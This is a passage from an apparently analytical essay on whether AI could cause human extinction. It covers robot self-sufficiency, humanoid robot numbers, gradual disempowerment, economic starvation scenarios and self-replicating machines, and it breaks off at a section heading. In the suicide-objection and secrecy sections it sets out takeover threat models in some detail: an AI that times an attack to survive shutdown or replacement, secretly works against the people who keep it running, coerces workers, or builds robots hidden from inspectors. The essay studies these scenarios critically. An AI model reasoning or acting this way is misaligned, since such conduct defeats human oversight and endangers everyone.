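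Cotra asked whether, once robots were good enough, forecasters should assume that production would keep doubling every year. Lee accepted that costs fall predictably as factories scale up, but said this would not make a robot easy to repair. He expected it to take 10 to 20 years to go from a prototype with all the abilities of a human body to between 100 million and a billion affordable robots.

Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left behind all the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart chip production. He argues that production depends on thousands of workers in Taiwan who know things such as which settings stop a particular machine from going wrong. Cotra gives two reasons why AI might need less time. Companies would profit from training AI to do those workers' jobs, so it might already have the knowledge. And a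 sufficiently intelligent AI could read the textbooks, do the work badly at first, and improve by trial and error.

Lee's thought experiment shows that restarting a chip industry from nothing would be slow, but it is weaker evidence about an AI that had worked in chip factories for years before people disappeared. But Collier pointed out that chips also depend on many less glamorous industries, which companies have less reason to automate individually. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to handle most of these, much as a language model trained on a wide range of text learned to code, converse and write essays at around the same time.

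AI might also do without humanoid robots. Cotra thinks a very intelligent AI could direct research leading to small, partly biological machines that can copy themselves. This possibility matters more for pathways to extinction that never need society's involvement. Lee accepts that a clever enough AI would probably "figure something out", but thinks this could take decades.

According to The Cognitive Revolution's *It's Crunch Time*, Cotra wrote in March 2026 that she had underestimated AI again, because some of her January predictions were already starting to come true. This supports her view that robots' brains may improve quickly, but does little to answer Lee's doubts about their bodies.

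### How few people could keep an AI going?

Cotra and Lee also discussed an earlier milestone, when AI would know how to do every job but lack the bodies to do some of them. It could then direct people who wore cameras and earpieces and did whatever it told them. These people would need no expertise, so the AI could replace a chip engineer with almost anyone who had working hands. Lee thinks this could be possible a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, though he hopes people would refuse to live that way.

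Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people, and Lee agrees. They disagree about how far the number could fall. Cotra suggests that millions of robots might do nearly all the work, with only thousands of people doing the rest, as in factories where someone still moves parts from one machine to the next. Lee thinks it would take far more people, probably tens of millions, because the remaining work is scattered across the world. If the AI needs a mineral from a mine in Chile, somebody must be at that mine to do what the machines can't. Other people would have to cut timber, climb telephone poles and crawl under buildings to connect cables.

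The number of people an AI would need depends partly on where the remaining work is. Suppose, using invented figures, that 30 million people keep AI running today and machines take over 99.9% of their work. The remaining work would occupy 30,000 people. But if that work were spread over 20,000 sites, and each site needed five people nearby in case something went wrong, the AI would need 100,000 people, most of whom would have little to do.

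An AI could reduce the number of people it needs by sending crews from site to site. It could also get by with fewer mines and factories, since it would itself have no use for much of what people produce, such as food, clothes and furniture. But its workers would still need food and clothes, and it is hard to say which industries AI could do without. Cotra wants researchers to map what people and machines each do in AI's supply chain and to track how many people it needs over time.

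If an AI trying to take over needed only a few hundred or a few thousand people to keep it running, it could rely on people it had coerced or who had chosen to help. Humanity would not be extinct as long as the AI kept them alive, but the AI would no longer need anyone else.

### Robots in factories and robots on stage

Counting robots gives a rough idea of how near this is. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, reports in *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* that five million industrial robots were in use in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier. Factories installed over 600,000 that year, 59% of them in China. The federation expects installations to reach 806,000 in 2029.

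These robots are much less flexible than people. *Embodied AI*, a report from MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, says that most robots in Chinese factories are fixed in place and built for a single purpose, such as assembly or sorting. They can make a factory far more productive, but few could move to another part of it to repair a pump.

Humanoid robots are meant to be more flexible, and their numbers are growing much faster. Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000 shipped in the first half of 2026, compared with its figure of 16,000 for all of 2025. DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026) gives a total of more than 38,000 for the first nine months of 2026.

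Other estimates differ, perhaps partly because analysts define humanoids differently. The research firm IDC put worldwide shipments at nearly 25,000 for the first half of 2026 (Koetsier, 2026, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*). *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) cites a Chinese industry group that counted over 40,000 from China alone in the same period. The research firm Omdia put 2025 shipments at just over 13,000, according to Fortune (2026).

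Most of these humanoids don't do the sort of work that would keep an AI running. By Counterpoint's count, more than 60% went to entertainment, research and collecting training data. About 4,000 went to manufacturing (13%) and warehouses (5%) over six months. MERICS reports that humanoids in Chinese factories mostly do limited tasks in small trials, and quotes the founder of UBTech, a leading manufacturer, as saying they are "only half as efficient as humans". In many impressive videos, the robots are following a script or a person is controlling them remotely.

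Growth could still make them numerous quite soon. IDC expects shipments to exceed 750,000 a year by 2030. That is 15 times the 50,000 that Counterpoint projects for 2026, so production would have to almost double every year. If it kept doubling, the total number ever made would be:

50,000 × (1 + 2 + 4 + … + 1,024) ≈ 102 million by the end of 2036

This happens to match Cotra's ten years and the lower end of the range Lee thinks would be needed. But if growth slowed to 30% a year after 2030, the total would not reach 100 million until 2044. Few new products keep doubling for a decade, and many of the earlier robots would have worn out by then.

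Lee said a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he was wrong. Shipments roughly tripled in 2026, which is some evidence for Cotra. AgiBot, the largest manufacturer, had made 20,000 humanoids by September. Lee also wanted to see robots become cheap and easy to repair. The average price fell from about $37,000 to just under $30,000 in a year, according to IDC, but shipment figures don't show how long a robot works before it breaks. *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (Global Times, 2026) describes long-term maintenance as an entirely separate challenge from building a prototype.

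### Which attackers would the suicide objection deter?

The suicide objection, like the claim that a superintelligence would preserve us because it needs us, applies only to an AI that wants to survive and knows that it depends on people. It doesn't apply to human misuse of AI. It also doesn't rule out a war that escalates because an AI system gives bad advice or misreads a warning, because no one, including the system, would have chosen extinction.

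AI Impacts accepts that its argument covers only AI systems with long-term goals, but adds that an AI without such goals would have less reason to seize power or kill people. That is a good reply for an AI that kills people to get something else, but not for one whose task is to kill people, because it could complete the task and then stop. AI Impacts itself notes that some humans commit murder-suicide.

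An AI could also overestimate its ability to survive without people. AI Impacts argues that a sensible AI would test every skill it needed before killing the people who had those skills, since even a robot with perfect hands would have to learn each job. But today's AI systems often attempt things they can't do, and an overconfident AI might kill everyone before discovering that it could not make chips.

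An AI that knew it depended on people would have a reason to delay an attack, but it might still attack early if waiting seemed worse. Suppose it gives itself a 30% chance of surviving without people if it attacks now. If it waits until it is self-sufficient, it will certainly survive an attack, but there is a 50% chance that people will shut it down first. Waiting therefore gives it a better chance of survival, 50% instead of 30%. If it learns that people are about to replace it, and its chance of lasting until it is self-sufficient falls to 10%, attacking now gives it the better chance.

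An AI could wait until it no longer needed people, and use them in the meantime. AI Impacts replies that it would have to persuade or enslave everyone in the world with the relevant skills, which would be much harder than winning over a chosen few. But the AI might not have to persuade them. Power-station workers and chip engineers already keep AI systems running because it is their job, and they would probably go on doing it if an AI were secretly working against them.

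An AI that kept people as workers forever would disempower humanity without causing its extinction. AI's dependence on people gives them some protection while it lasts, but the suicide objection gives no reason to expect that AI will always need them.

### Could an AI build what it needs in secret?

In *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, Alexey Turchin argues that an AI that wanted to rule a world without humans would need robots that could operate without them. Without those robots, he says, it might still kill everyone and itself, or rule by enslaving people. So an AI would need robots to outlive humanity, but not necessarily to cause its extinction.

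Turchin thinks that ordinary robots and factories would be hard to hide, so people could attack them before they were finished. Until then, the AI would depend on data centres and electricity, both of which people could cut off. He therefore imagines an AI that first takes control of one country through human figureheads and builds its robots there before attacking other countries. The robots would make more robots, though chip factories would be the main difficulty.

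He suggests that this might take about a year, but also says that the robot economy would have to grow to roughly the size of the whole world's. Those two claims are hard to reconcile. The world took decades to acquire its five million industrial robots, with millions of human workers, open trade and no need for secrecy. A country that tried to do far more in a year would have to import enormous amounts of machinery and materials, and other governments would very probably ask why.

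AI Impacts similarly suggests that people testing an AI may find it very hard to tell whether it is lying about its goals, but much easier to notice that it is making semiconductors or running its own power grid. Secrecy matters much less if people want the robot factories for their own reasons, as they do in *AI 2027*, because inspectors would expect to see them.

### Why companies might end the dependence anyway

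Companies have commercial reasons to make AI less dependent on people, regardless of any AI's goals. Cotra expects AI companies, chip factories and equipment makers to race to automate their work as soon as AI can do it, because production would become faster and cheaper. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay this by more than a couple of years. AI companies already want more chips than the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can supply, and Collier noted that efforts to build chip factories in America face a shortage of trained workers.

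Other industries have similar reasons. The International Federation of Robotics expects labour shortages and high wages to increase demand for robots, and its *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026) reports that the Chinese government has made robotics central to its five-year plan. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* reports that the carmaker Tesla and the robot company Figure AI plan production lines where robots help to build robots.

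Price is still an obstacle. MERICS cites a Chinese securities firm's estimate that a humanoid could cost no more than 160,000 yuan, about $24,000, to pay for itself in two years by replacing a worker who costs 80,000 yuan a year. Industrial humanoids in China cost 300,000 to 500,000 yuan on average. A robot that did only half a worker's job could cost no more than 80,000 yuan, unless it worked longer hours.

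Lee doubts that profit would lead companies to replace everyone. He expects them to automate 95% to 99% of a job, hire a person for the rest, and expand the whole operation. He thinks that person is often much cheaper than a robot that could do everything. A company also has no reason to pay for a factory that could keep running if all its customers were dead.

If he is right, commercial automation would stop before AI systems became self-sufficient, but it would give them most of the machines they needed and leave fewer jobs that only people could do. An AI that had already taken power could then automate the remaining jobs at a loss.

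## Could the economy and institutions drive people extinct without anyone intending it?

Companies may automate nearly all work because it is profitable, regardless of their AI systems' goals. Some researchers think this could eventually kill everyone, even if nobody intended it. Companies pay people because they need workers and customers, and governments look after people partly because they need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI can fill most of these roles, companies and governments will have less reason to keep people alive and well.

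### How people could lose their influence

Gradual disempowerment is the step-by-step loss of human influence as AI replaces people in the economy, culture and government. The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit and five colleagues made the idea well known in a paper of January 2025. They describe the loss in three areas:

- **The economy.** People earn money because employers need their labour, and by spending it they tell companies what to make. If AI does the work more cheaply, wages fall, and companies increasingly make what other companies' machines need.
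- **Culture.** Ideas and habits have always needed living people to carry them. As Tom Davidson puts it in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, this has limited culture to forms that keep people productive, and therefore alive. AI systems that write for each other could spread ideas without that limit.
- **The state.** A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies, and uses machines as police and clerks, loses little by ignoring its citizens.

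People normally use their power in one area to correct problems in another. Voters can tax a company that has grown too rich, workers can strike against a government, and journalists can expose both. Kulveit and colleagues argue that when people lose power in one area, they are less able to make these corrections, so losses in other areas become harder to reverse. Jedlička (2026) reports in *Why do we need social singularity?* that they describe an effectively irreversible drift in which institutions slowly stop serving human interests.

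They also think it would not be enough for each AI system to do what its designers intend. A company's AI could faithfully serve the company, and a ministry's AI the ministry, while nobody looked after the people outside those institutions.

People can hand work to machines without being disempowered. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that to keep meaningful control, people need a practical way to challenge decisions and change the arrangements, but they don't have to supervise every action or understand every part of a system. The existential concern begins when people permanently lose the ability to make those challenges and changes.

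Even then, people might live on. Jedlička notes that Kulveit and colleagues compare people in one extreme version of this scenario to "cattle in an industrial farm", alive but with no say. Kulveit and colleagues consider extinction plausible mainly because human flourishing takes a large share of the world's resources, and people without influence might not get that share. Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, thinks people would be unlikely to survive for long.

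Oil-rich countries show what can happen when a government doesn't need its people's taxes. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing AI use, argues that such governments have little incentive to look after their citizens, and that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. The poverty claim is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments spend oil money on public jobs and health care, and where people typically live into their late seventies. Neither country lets its citizens vote out their ruler, which suggests that a government can do without its people's taxes and deny them power, but still keep them alive. However, those rulers may be generous partly because they fear a revolt, and a ruler with machines that reliably obeyed would have less reason to fear one.

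### Would owners and voters keep their share?

Rob Wiblin raised an objection when he interviewed David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, on the *80,000 Hours* podcast. If people own all the AI systems, the profits go to people, so humanity as a whole doesn't lose income.

That is true of the total, but most people own little. Shareholders' income also depends on courts and governments that enforce their rights. A person who lived entirely on dividends in an automated economy and lost them could not go back to work, as people who lose their savings today usually can. Owning shares would therefore protect people only as long as they kept some political power.

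*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes that AI agents act through companies with human owners. It argues that people will keep the power to vote and to regulate AI, and that governments can redistribute income to those who lose their jobs. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that people could keep the vote and still lose real power. In its account, officials who see public debate as slow and easily distracted hand more decisions to AI. People then lose the skills to make those decisions themselves, and eventually they can no longer judge or challenge what the AI decides.

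The British monarchy shows that a person can keep formal authority with almost no real power. The monarch still has to approve every law, but none has refused since 1708. However, British monarchs knew they were losing power. Charles I fought a civil war and was executed, and James II fled the country. This history makes it more plausible that voters could keep the vote but lose their power, though less plausible that they would lose it without a struggle.

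### Damage that builds up

Other researchers expect AI to weaken society without necessarily replacing people. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) argue that even the AI of that time could make other disasters more likely. They call it a risk factor, something that raises the chance of an existential catastrophe, or makes people less able to respond to one, without necessarily being a catastrophe itself.

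They suggest that competition over AI could raise tensions between nuclear powers and encourage developers to cut corners on safety. Social media algorithms that reward anger could also divide the public, making it harder for parliaments to pass laws about serious dangers. False information could lead people to refuse vaccines in a pandemic or oppose action on climate change. They do not expect AI to make asteroids or supervolcanoes much more dangerous, except by leaving societies less able to respond.

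Misinformation hampered the response to COVID-19, so at least one of these routes is realistic. But Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen don't estimate how much AI adds to any danger, and they largely leave out its benefits, such as faster vaccine development. A risk factor multiplies an existing danger. For example, if the chance of nuclear war killing everyone this century were 1 in 10,000, and AI tripled the chance of war, the risk would rise to 3 in 10,000. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen also count a permanent dictatorship as an existential catastrophe, so some of their routes involve no deaths.

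Kasirzadeh's "perfect storm" scenario, set in 2040, combines many such harms. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. Governments have failed to pay everyone a basic income because companies resist the taxes it would require. Fake videos have made rational public debate nearly impossible, surveillance has destroyed trust in governments, and criminals can break into household devices.

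Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and nobody knows which warnings to believe. Governments are too busy with their own crises to help each other, regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilization collapses permanently. None of the earlier harms could have caused the collapse alone, but together they have left society too weak to recover from the attack.

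Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilizations have collapsed without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is far more closely connected, and that COVID-19 showed how quickly one region's crisis can become everyone's. This is a good reason to think that a collapse could be worldwide, but it doesn't show that the collapse would kill everyone, since it would affect the most isolated communities least. Her scenario fits her definition of existential risk, which includes a decline that humanity can't recover from, but it falls well short of extinction.

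### How a food market could starve people

Critch and Tsimerman go further than Kasirzadeh and describe how most people would die. In their story of unintentional omnicide, humanoid robots become common in 2027, and people start to see them as friends. Some countries grant them legal rights, and later let AI systems run for office. In 2030 robots join the workforce as legal persons, pledging to give their earnings to charity and pay small dividends to their creators and supporters. They soon do most of the world's producing and consuming, and humans become a minority of voters.

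In more and more places, landowners can then earn more by covering fields with solar panels than by growing food. Pollution that doesn't harm machines increases. People protest, but they have no money or votes, and machines kill those who turn violent. Within a few years of farming ending worldwide, most of the remaining humans die, mainly of hunger.

The dates already look too early, because factories and warehouses were using so few humanoid robots in 2026. But the economic logic does not depend on the dates, and a simple example can illustrate it. The figures in the example are invented, except for the world's population and land areas.

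Suppose that a hectare of farmland grows 5 tonnes of grain a year and a person needs a quarter of a tonne, so the hectare feeds 20 people. Seed, fuel and machinery cost $1,000 a year. The farmer must also pay at least as much rent, *R*, as someone who wants the site for machines. Each person's food for a year then costs:

(1,000 + *R*) ÷ 20 dollars

| Rent a machine owner would pay for the hectare | Food for one person for a year | Share of a $10,000 income | Share of a $500 income |
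|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | $75 | Under 1% | 15% |
| $5,000 | $300 | 3% | 60% |
| $50,000 | $2,550 | About 26% | More than five times the income |

If people still earn $10,000, farming survives even at the highest rent, because people will pay the higher price for food. If automation has cut their income to $500, they can barely afford enough food when the rent is $5,000, and they starve when it is $50,000. Falling wages and rising rents are therefore much more dangerous together than separately. Landowners could cause this starvation without wishing anyone harm, just by accepting the highest offer for their land.

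Ownership could change the result. Someone who owns a twentieth of a hectare, enough to feed one person, would collect $2,500 in rent at the highest price and pay $2,550 for food. A higher rent would not widen this $50 gap, because it would raise the owner's income as much as the price of food. If everyone had an equal share of the world's 1.5 billion hectares of cropland, each person would own about 0.18 hectares and earn about $9,000 a year from it. The people at risk are those who own neither land nor shares in the machines.

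Governments could also tax the machine owners. Feeding 8.2 billion people at $2,550 each would cost about $21 trillion a year and take 410 million hectares of cropland. If machine owners rented the rest of the cropland at $50,000 a hectare, they would pay about $54 trillion, so a tax of about 38% on those rents would buy food for everyone. It would be simpler to pass a law reserving the 410 million hectares for farming, so that farmers would not have to compete with machine owners for that land. The reserved area would be only about 3% of the world's land outside Antarctica.

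A rich machine economy could therefore feed everyone cheaply, and hunger would result from a political failure. Critch and Tsimerman's story includes such a failure. It depends on governments giving robots legal rights and votes, and then on machines using force against people who resist.

That use of force makes the story less unintentional than its label suggests. The machines deliberately kill the protesters as pests, and farming might have returned if the protesters had won. Force would also be needed against people who grow their own food on their own land. Someone would have to take or poison that land to stop these families eating, because a market can only raise the price of food in the shops.

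### Have people starved this way before?

Between two and three million people died in the Bengal famine of 1943. The economist Amartya Sen later argued that the food supply was not unusually low, and that many labourers starved because the price of rice had risen much faster than their wages. Some historians think shortages mattered more. If Sen is right, large numbers of people can starve without any plan to kill them and without a collapse in farming.

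But the great majority of Bengalis survived, and people who grew their own rice generally did better than those who had to buy it. Sen also observed that democracies with a free press have avoided major famines, because their leaders fear losing elections. His observation gives some support to the view that voters would keep themselves fed, but it also explains why Kulveit and colleagues worry that elections could stop mattering.

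There is also plenty of land left. American solar developers often offer farmers several times the normal rent for cropland, yet farming continues, because the developers want only a small part of it. A hectare of solar panels generates very roughly 0.7 gigawatt-hours a year, and the world uses about 31,000 terawatt-hours of electricity. Solar panels could therefore supply all of it from:

31,000,000 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 44 million hectares

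That is about 3% of the area of the world's cropland. Solar panels would cover an area equal to all of it only if people and machines used about 34 times as much electricity as today. Electricity use would take about 120 years to reach that level if it grew 3% a year, but only about five if it doubled every year. Machine owners would probably fill sunny deserts first, since panels don't need fertile soil. The danger of being priced out of food therefore depends on industry expanding extremely fast, much like the expansion that could make the Earth uninhabitable after an AI takeover.

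### A slow decline in births

People could also die out because they had too few children. AI companions might replace some human relationships, and a culture made largely by machines might give people little encouragement to start families. If each generation were half the size of the one before, the population would fall from 8.2 billion to below 5,000 after:

log₂(8,200,000,000 ÷ 5,000) ≈ 21 generations, or about 600 years

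Low birth rates could cause extinction without anyone killing people or taking their food. But birth rates would have to stay low in every group for centuries, and groups that had more children would make up a growing share of the population. Six hundred years would also give people a long time to notice the problem and respond. Low birth rates are therefore unlikely to cause extinction unless something prevented people from having children at all.

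### Industries that no longer need people

Critch defends the idea behind the story more fully in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024). He divides the economy in two. The machine economy consists of industries needed to make and maintain machines, such as mining, construction, manufacturing, utilities and freight. The human economy consists of industries that serve people but not machines, such as farming, health care, education and entertainment. Once the machine economy can run without people, he expects it to grow at the expense of the human economy until pollution, exhausted resources, war or some combination kills everyone.

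He gives an 85% chance of human extinction from AI. Of this, 35 percentage points come from losing control of one of the first highly capable systems. The other 50 come from the slower industrial process, with the last people dying between 2040 and 2050. If people survived the first danger, his figures would therefore imply that the second had this chance of killing them:

50 ÷ 65 ≈ 77%

This number is very high, and it is a personal judgement. Critch expects between 1% and 10% of people to knowingly accept the replacement of humanity by machines, an attitude he calls successionism. Some of these people would be selfish or short-sighted, some would dislike humanity, and some would see AI systems as humanity's children. Based on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, he thinks more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, already feel this way. That is worrying if true, but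 those conversations weren't a survey, and people who tell a colleague that humanity deserves to be replaced may not act on that belief.

Successionism supplies a step missing from the economic argument. Human owners whose machines obey them can keep themselves fed however poor everyone else becomes. In the land example, 250 hectares would feed 5,000 people. For everyone to die, every owner in the world would have to lose control of their machines, be killed, or decline to keep even a small farm running. Otherwise, the economic process could end in mass starvation and rule by a tiny elite, but it would not cause human extinction.

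In Critch's version, most people would not want extinction, but he expects a powerful minority to foresee it and carry on, so it would not be entirely unintended. He thinks this minority could win because companies that spend nothing on people would outcompete companies that spend money on them.

How strong this advantage would be depends on the cost of keeping people alive. Suppose one group of companies reinvests everything and doubles in size every year, while another spends 3% of its output on people and grows by 97%. After ten years, the second group would be smaller than the first by:

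1 − (1.97 ÷ 2)¹⁰ ≈ 14%

The humane companies would take about 46 years to fall to half the size of the less scrupulous ones. That handicap is too small to drive them out of business quickly, and it would shrink if the cost of feeding people stayed the same while the economy grew. Competition would be much more dangerous if the less scrupulous companies could use a small lead to seize the humane companies' land, or if their pollution killed people the humane companies were trying to protect.

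### Would this already be a loss of control?

Some critics think an economy able to starve humanity would already be out of human control, because people who could still give orders to the machines would order them to grow food. They conclude that gradual disempowerment adds little to the fear of an AI takeover. One reader of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* similarly argued that "corrigible" AI, which lets people correct it, would solve this problem. Davidson thinks the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment involve either AI systems with the wrong goals or a few people taking power from the rest.

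Kulveit disagrees, because each AI could obey its owner without anyone being in charge of the whole system. People have often failed to stop collective harms for this reason. Every fishing crew may want the fish to survive, but each catches as many as it can because the others will. Similarly, each company may replace its workers with AI to keep up with its rivals, even if all their managers would prefer that people still had jobs.

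That is a convincing explanation of how people could lose jobs and influence while their machines obeyed them. It is less convincing once people begin to starve. A fishing crew that stops fishing loses its income, whereas owners who agree to reserve 3% of the land give up very little and save billions of lives, perhaps including their own families'. If the owners fail to do this, either their machines have stopped obeying them or they don't care enough about saving those lives. So the critics seem right about the last steps to extinction, but gradual disempowerment could still make a takeover easy.

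Critch partly accepts this. If everyone were dead by 2035, he would expect loss of control to be the cause. The industrial process he describes would take longer, and his proposed remedy is also slow. He wants to build up the industries that serve people, so that large companies have a financial interest in keeping people alive and will lobby for laws that protect them. He has started a health-care AI company, which shows that he takes the argument seriously but also gives him a stake in it. He recognizes that the lobbying could succeed only while people still had some economic or political power.

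### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that gradual scenarios misjudge how society would respond. In these scenarios, he says, feedback only makes things worse, and people watch passively as they lose everything. He expects people to notice, argue, organize and fight. People with jobs in AI might form one political bloc and people who had lost their jobs another. Countries would also follow different paths, because Europe, China and the United States have very different laws and institutions. Widespread fear of powerful AI could prevent it from arriving, a possibility he calls a "social singularity".

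His criticism is a little too sweeping. Kasirzadeh includes protests and riots, and her diagram of accumulating risk allows for temporary recoveries. But she mostly treats conflict as making matters worse. For example, citizens resist surveillance, so governments watch them more closely. Kulveit and colleagues consider a revolution but assume that security forces equipped with AI would hold it off.

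The disagreement comes down to whether people can still correct the system after they have lost much of their influence. Suppose, with invented figures, that people start with 100 units of influence and AI takes away 12% of what remains each year. If people also win back 10% of everything they have lost each year, their influence, *x*, settles where the two balance:

0.12*x* = 0.10(100 − *x*), so *x* ≈ 45

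People would end up with less than half of their original influence, but they would keep it. Now suppose that people with half as much influence are only half as good at winning it back. Each year they would regain:

0.10 × (*x* ÷ 100) × (100 − *x*)

This is always less than 0.12*x*, so their influence would fall towards zero. If AI took away only 5% a year, even the second version would settle at 50. Jedlička is right that a scenario with no correction is unrealistic, but correction has to begin early enough and be strong enough to produce a good result.

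His historical examples show that people resist technology that threatens their living, though not always successfully. English textile workers, the Luddites, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. The British government crushed both movements, but later workers did better through unions and the vote. However, strikes are powerful because employers need the strikers, and full automation would remove that need. Protests, elections and sabotage don't depend on it in the same way.

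There are already signs of resistance. Jedlička cites hunger strikes against AI development in 2025, attempts by 2026 to spoil the data that companies train AI on, and the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike, in which the union demanded rules on the use of AI. He adds that many workers whose jobs AI now threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better at organizing than earlier workers were. He accepts that the protests are too small to stop the spread of AI, that governments might suppress larger ones, and that some paths could still end in disempowerment.

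People also show signs of depending on AI. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude to see whether the AI was distorting people's beliefs, replacing their values or leading them to act against those values. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but were more common on personal subjects such as relationships. The paper suggests that people may first lose work to teams of humans and AI. If these teams are more productive but their human members let the AI make the value judgements, important work could drift away from what people want before AI replaces anyone completely.

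Jedlička also describes a 2026 experiment in which children grew attached within days to robots that couldn't speak, and turned to them for comfort when their mothers were away. These studies suggest that people readily rely on machines, and the protests suggest that some people object, but neither is much evidence about extinction. People who hug robots or send messages written by chatbots can still vote, own property and buy food. Extinction would require people to lose the power to secure food, land and clean air, and then fail to regain it even when their lives depended on it.

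## Is there any pathway that would not need society at all?

An economy that starved people would rely on owners, markets and governments until very late, and engineered pandemics, cyberattacks, wars and AI takeovers all need society somewhere too. A sceptic could turn this pattern into a general argument:

1. Software can affect the world only through some channel, such as a screen that someone reads, a bank account or a machine it controls.
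2. People build, supply or staff every such channel.
3. Therefore every pathway from AI to human extinction passes through society.

Richards and colleagues say that species have driven others extinct by competing with them for resources, hunting them, or changing their environment. They argue that AI acting alone can do none of these, because people provide its energy and chips, it cannot physically hunt anyone, and people decide how much its data centres grow.

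### What the argument leaves out

Software needs a channel, such as people who follow its instructions, to affect the physical world. That need limits an AI only if somebody is able and willing to close the channel. A dictator who never leaves the palace also acts only through other people, and dictators have killed millions.

People now build, supply or staff every channel, but that would change if machines took over the work. Richards and colleagues accept this, and list what would have to run without people, including mining, shipping, power plants, chip factories, data-centre construction, cable-laying and all the logistics. In 2023 they expected automating all of this to take a long time because robots were improving much more slowly than software. Forecasters now disagree about whether it will take about ten years or about fifty.

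"Passes through" is also weaker than "needs", because a pathway could begin with human engineers and continue after the last engineer was dead. Pathways that pass through society can also differ in how much of it they need. One might take a single employee an afternoon, while another might take millions of workers decades, and far fewer people would have a chance to stop the first.

One of Richards and colleagues' own examples counts against the sceptic. In the Late Devonian period, plants diversified rapidly and changed the atmosphere, which scientists believe helped cause a mass extinction of three-quarters of all species. Richards and colleagues use this to show that intelligence doesn't decide which species survive. But the plants also needed no help from the animals that died. Plants can make more plants from soil, air and sunlight, and AI systems can't yet do anything similar.

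### From a sealed vault to a robot economy

The sceptic's argument holds for an AI on a computer in a locked vault, with no network connection and a screen that nobody reads. However clever that AI is, it can't kill anyone, but nobody would pay to run such a machine. As soon as somebody reads an answer, the AI can affect the outside world through that person, and Sienicki and Sienicki point out that even a well-intentioned user may follow a mistaken recommendation.

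Now suppose that the AI gets one brief contact with the world, after which the harm spreads by itself. Switching the AI off would no longer stop it. Soot and greenhouse gases spread without people's help, but releasing enough of them would take an arsenal or an enormous chemical industry. The AI would therefore need something that starts small and grows without people. A pathogen comes closest, but it needs hosts who keep meeting each other.

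Even if such a process existed, it would not strictly refute the claim that society must be working at some point along the pathway, because society would be working at the moment of contact. But the claim would then be little comfort, since people might have only an afternoon to notice anything.

An AI that already controlled a self-sufficient industry would not need society to cause human extinction. If every government, company and market vanished the next day, the AI would lose nothing it needed and would face less resistance.

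An industry that maintains and replaces itself without people is very probably possible in principle. The human economy already consists of physical bodies that maintain machines and replace themselves, and no known law of physics requires those bodies to be human. So if the pathway starts once that industry is running, the claim that no technology could ever remove the need for society is very probably false. This doesn't make the pathway likely, because the example assumes that the AI already has the industry, which is the hardest part to get.

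### Self-replicating machines

Some people think an AI could do without robot factories. Yudkowsky has suggested that it might design microscopic machines that copy themselves using sunlight and common elements from the air. Turchin explains the appeal of this idea in *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*. Such machines could multiply within days without human workers, and would be much easier to hide than robot factories.

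Growth by copying is what would make a tiny start sufficient. If one gram of such machines doubled in mass every day, the time to reach a billion tonnes, about twice the weight of all living people, would be:

log₂(10¹⁵) ≈ 50 days

Nothing in nature keeps multiplying exponentially forever. If a bacterium and its descendants divided unchecked every 20 minutes, they would weigh nearly 5,000 tonnes after a day, but bacteria run out of food and other organisms eat them. Self-replicating machines would also need energy and materials, and would have to get rid of heat.

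The best evidence that such machines are possible is that life exists. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, describes algae as tiny solar-powered factories that copy themselves. Algae show that microscopic things can replicate, but they have lived alongside animals for hundreds of millions of years, and their existence doesn't settle whether anyone could design a kind that would kill every human.

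Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularized the idea of building objects atom by atom, thinks it has become more practical. He wrote in 1981 that learning to design proteins would open a path to machines that could do this, and in *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies* he argues that AI has removed an obstacle on that path. Proteins already do precise chemistry in every living cell, which partly answers the chemist Richard Smalley's old objection, quoted in *Grey goo is unlikely*, that controlling individual atoms takes "something very much like an enzyme". But machines that relied on enzymes might share many of the weaknesses of living cells, such as needing water and mild temperatures.

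Attempts to build with harder materials have been discouraging. *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023), by a computational physicist who writes as titotal, describes what happened to the Nanofactory Collaboration, a project that began in the early 2000s. Its members hoped to complete the first three of four stages by 2023 and to sell working factories by 2030. Nearly all of them were theorists. The one experimental team spent ten months on the intended material, obtained a few blurred images of its surface, and switched to an easier material. The project seems to have ended in the early 2010s without placing a single atom as planned.

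This was a small group with less money than it wanted, so its failure is weak evidence about what a much more capable AI could do. It is better evidence that a design that looks sound on paper can fail for practical reasons. Even the proposed product would have depended on society. The Nanofactory Collaboration describes a machine, perhaps small enough for a desktop, that would need electricity, cooling and a supply of simple chemicals.

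### Could an AI design them without a laboratory?

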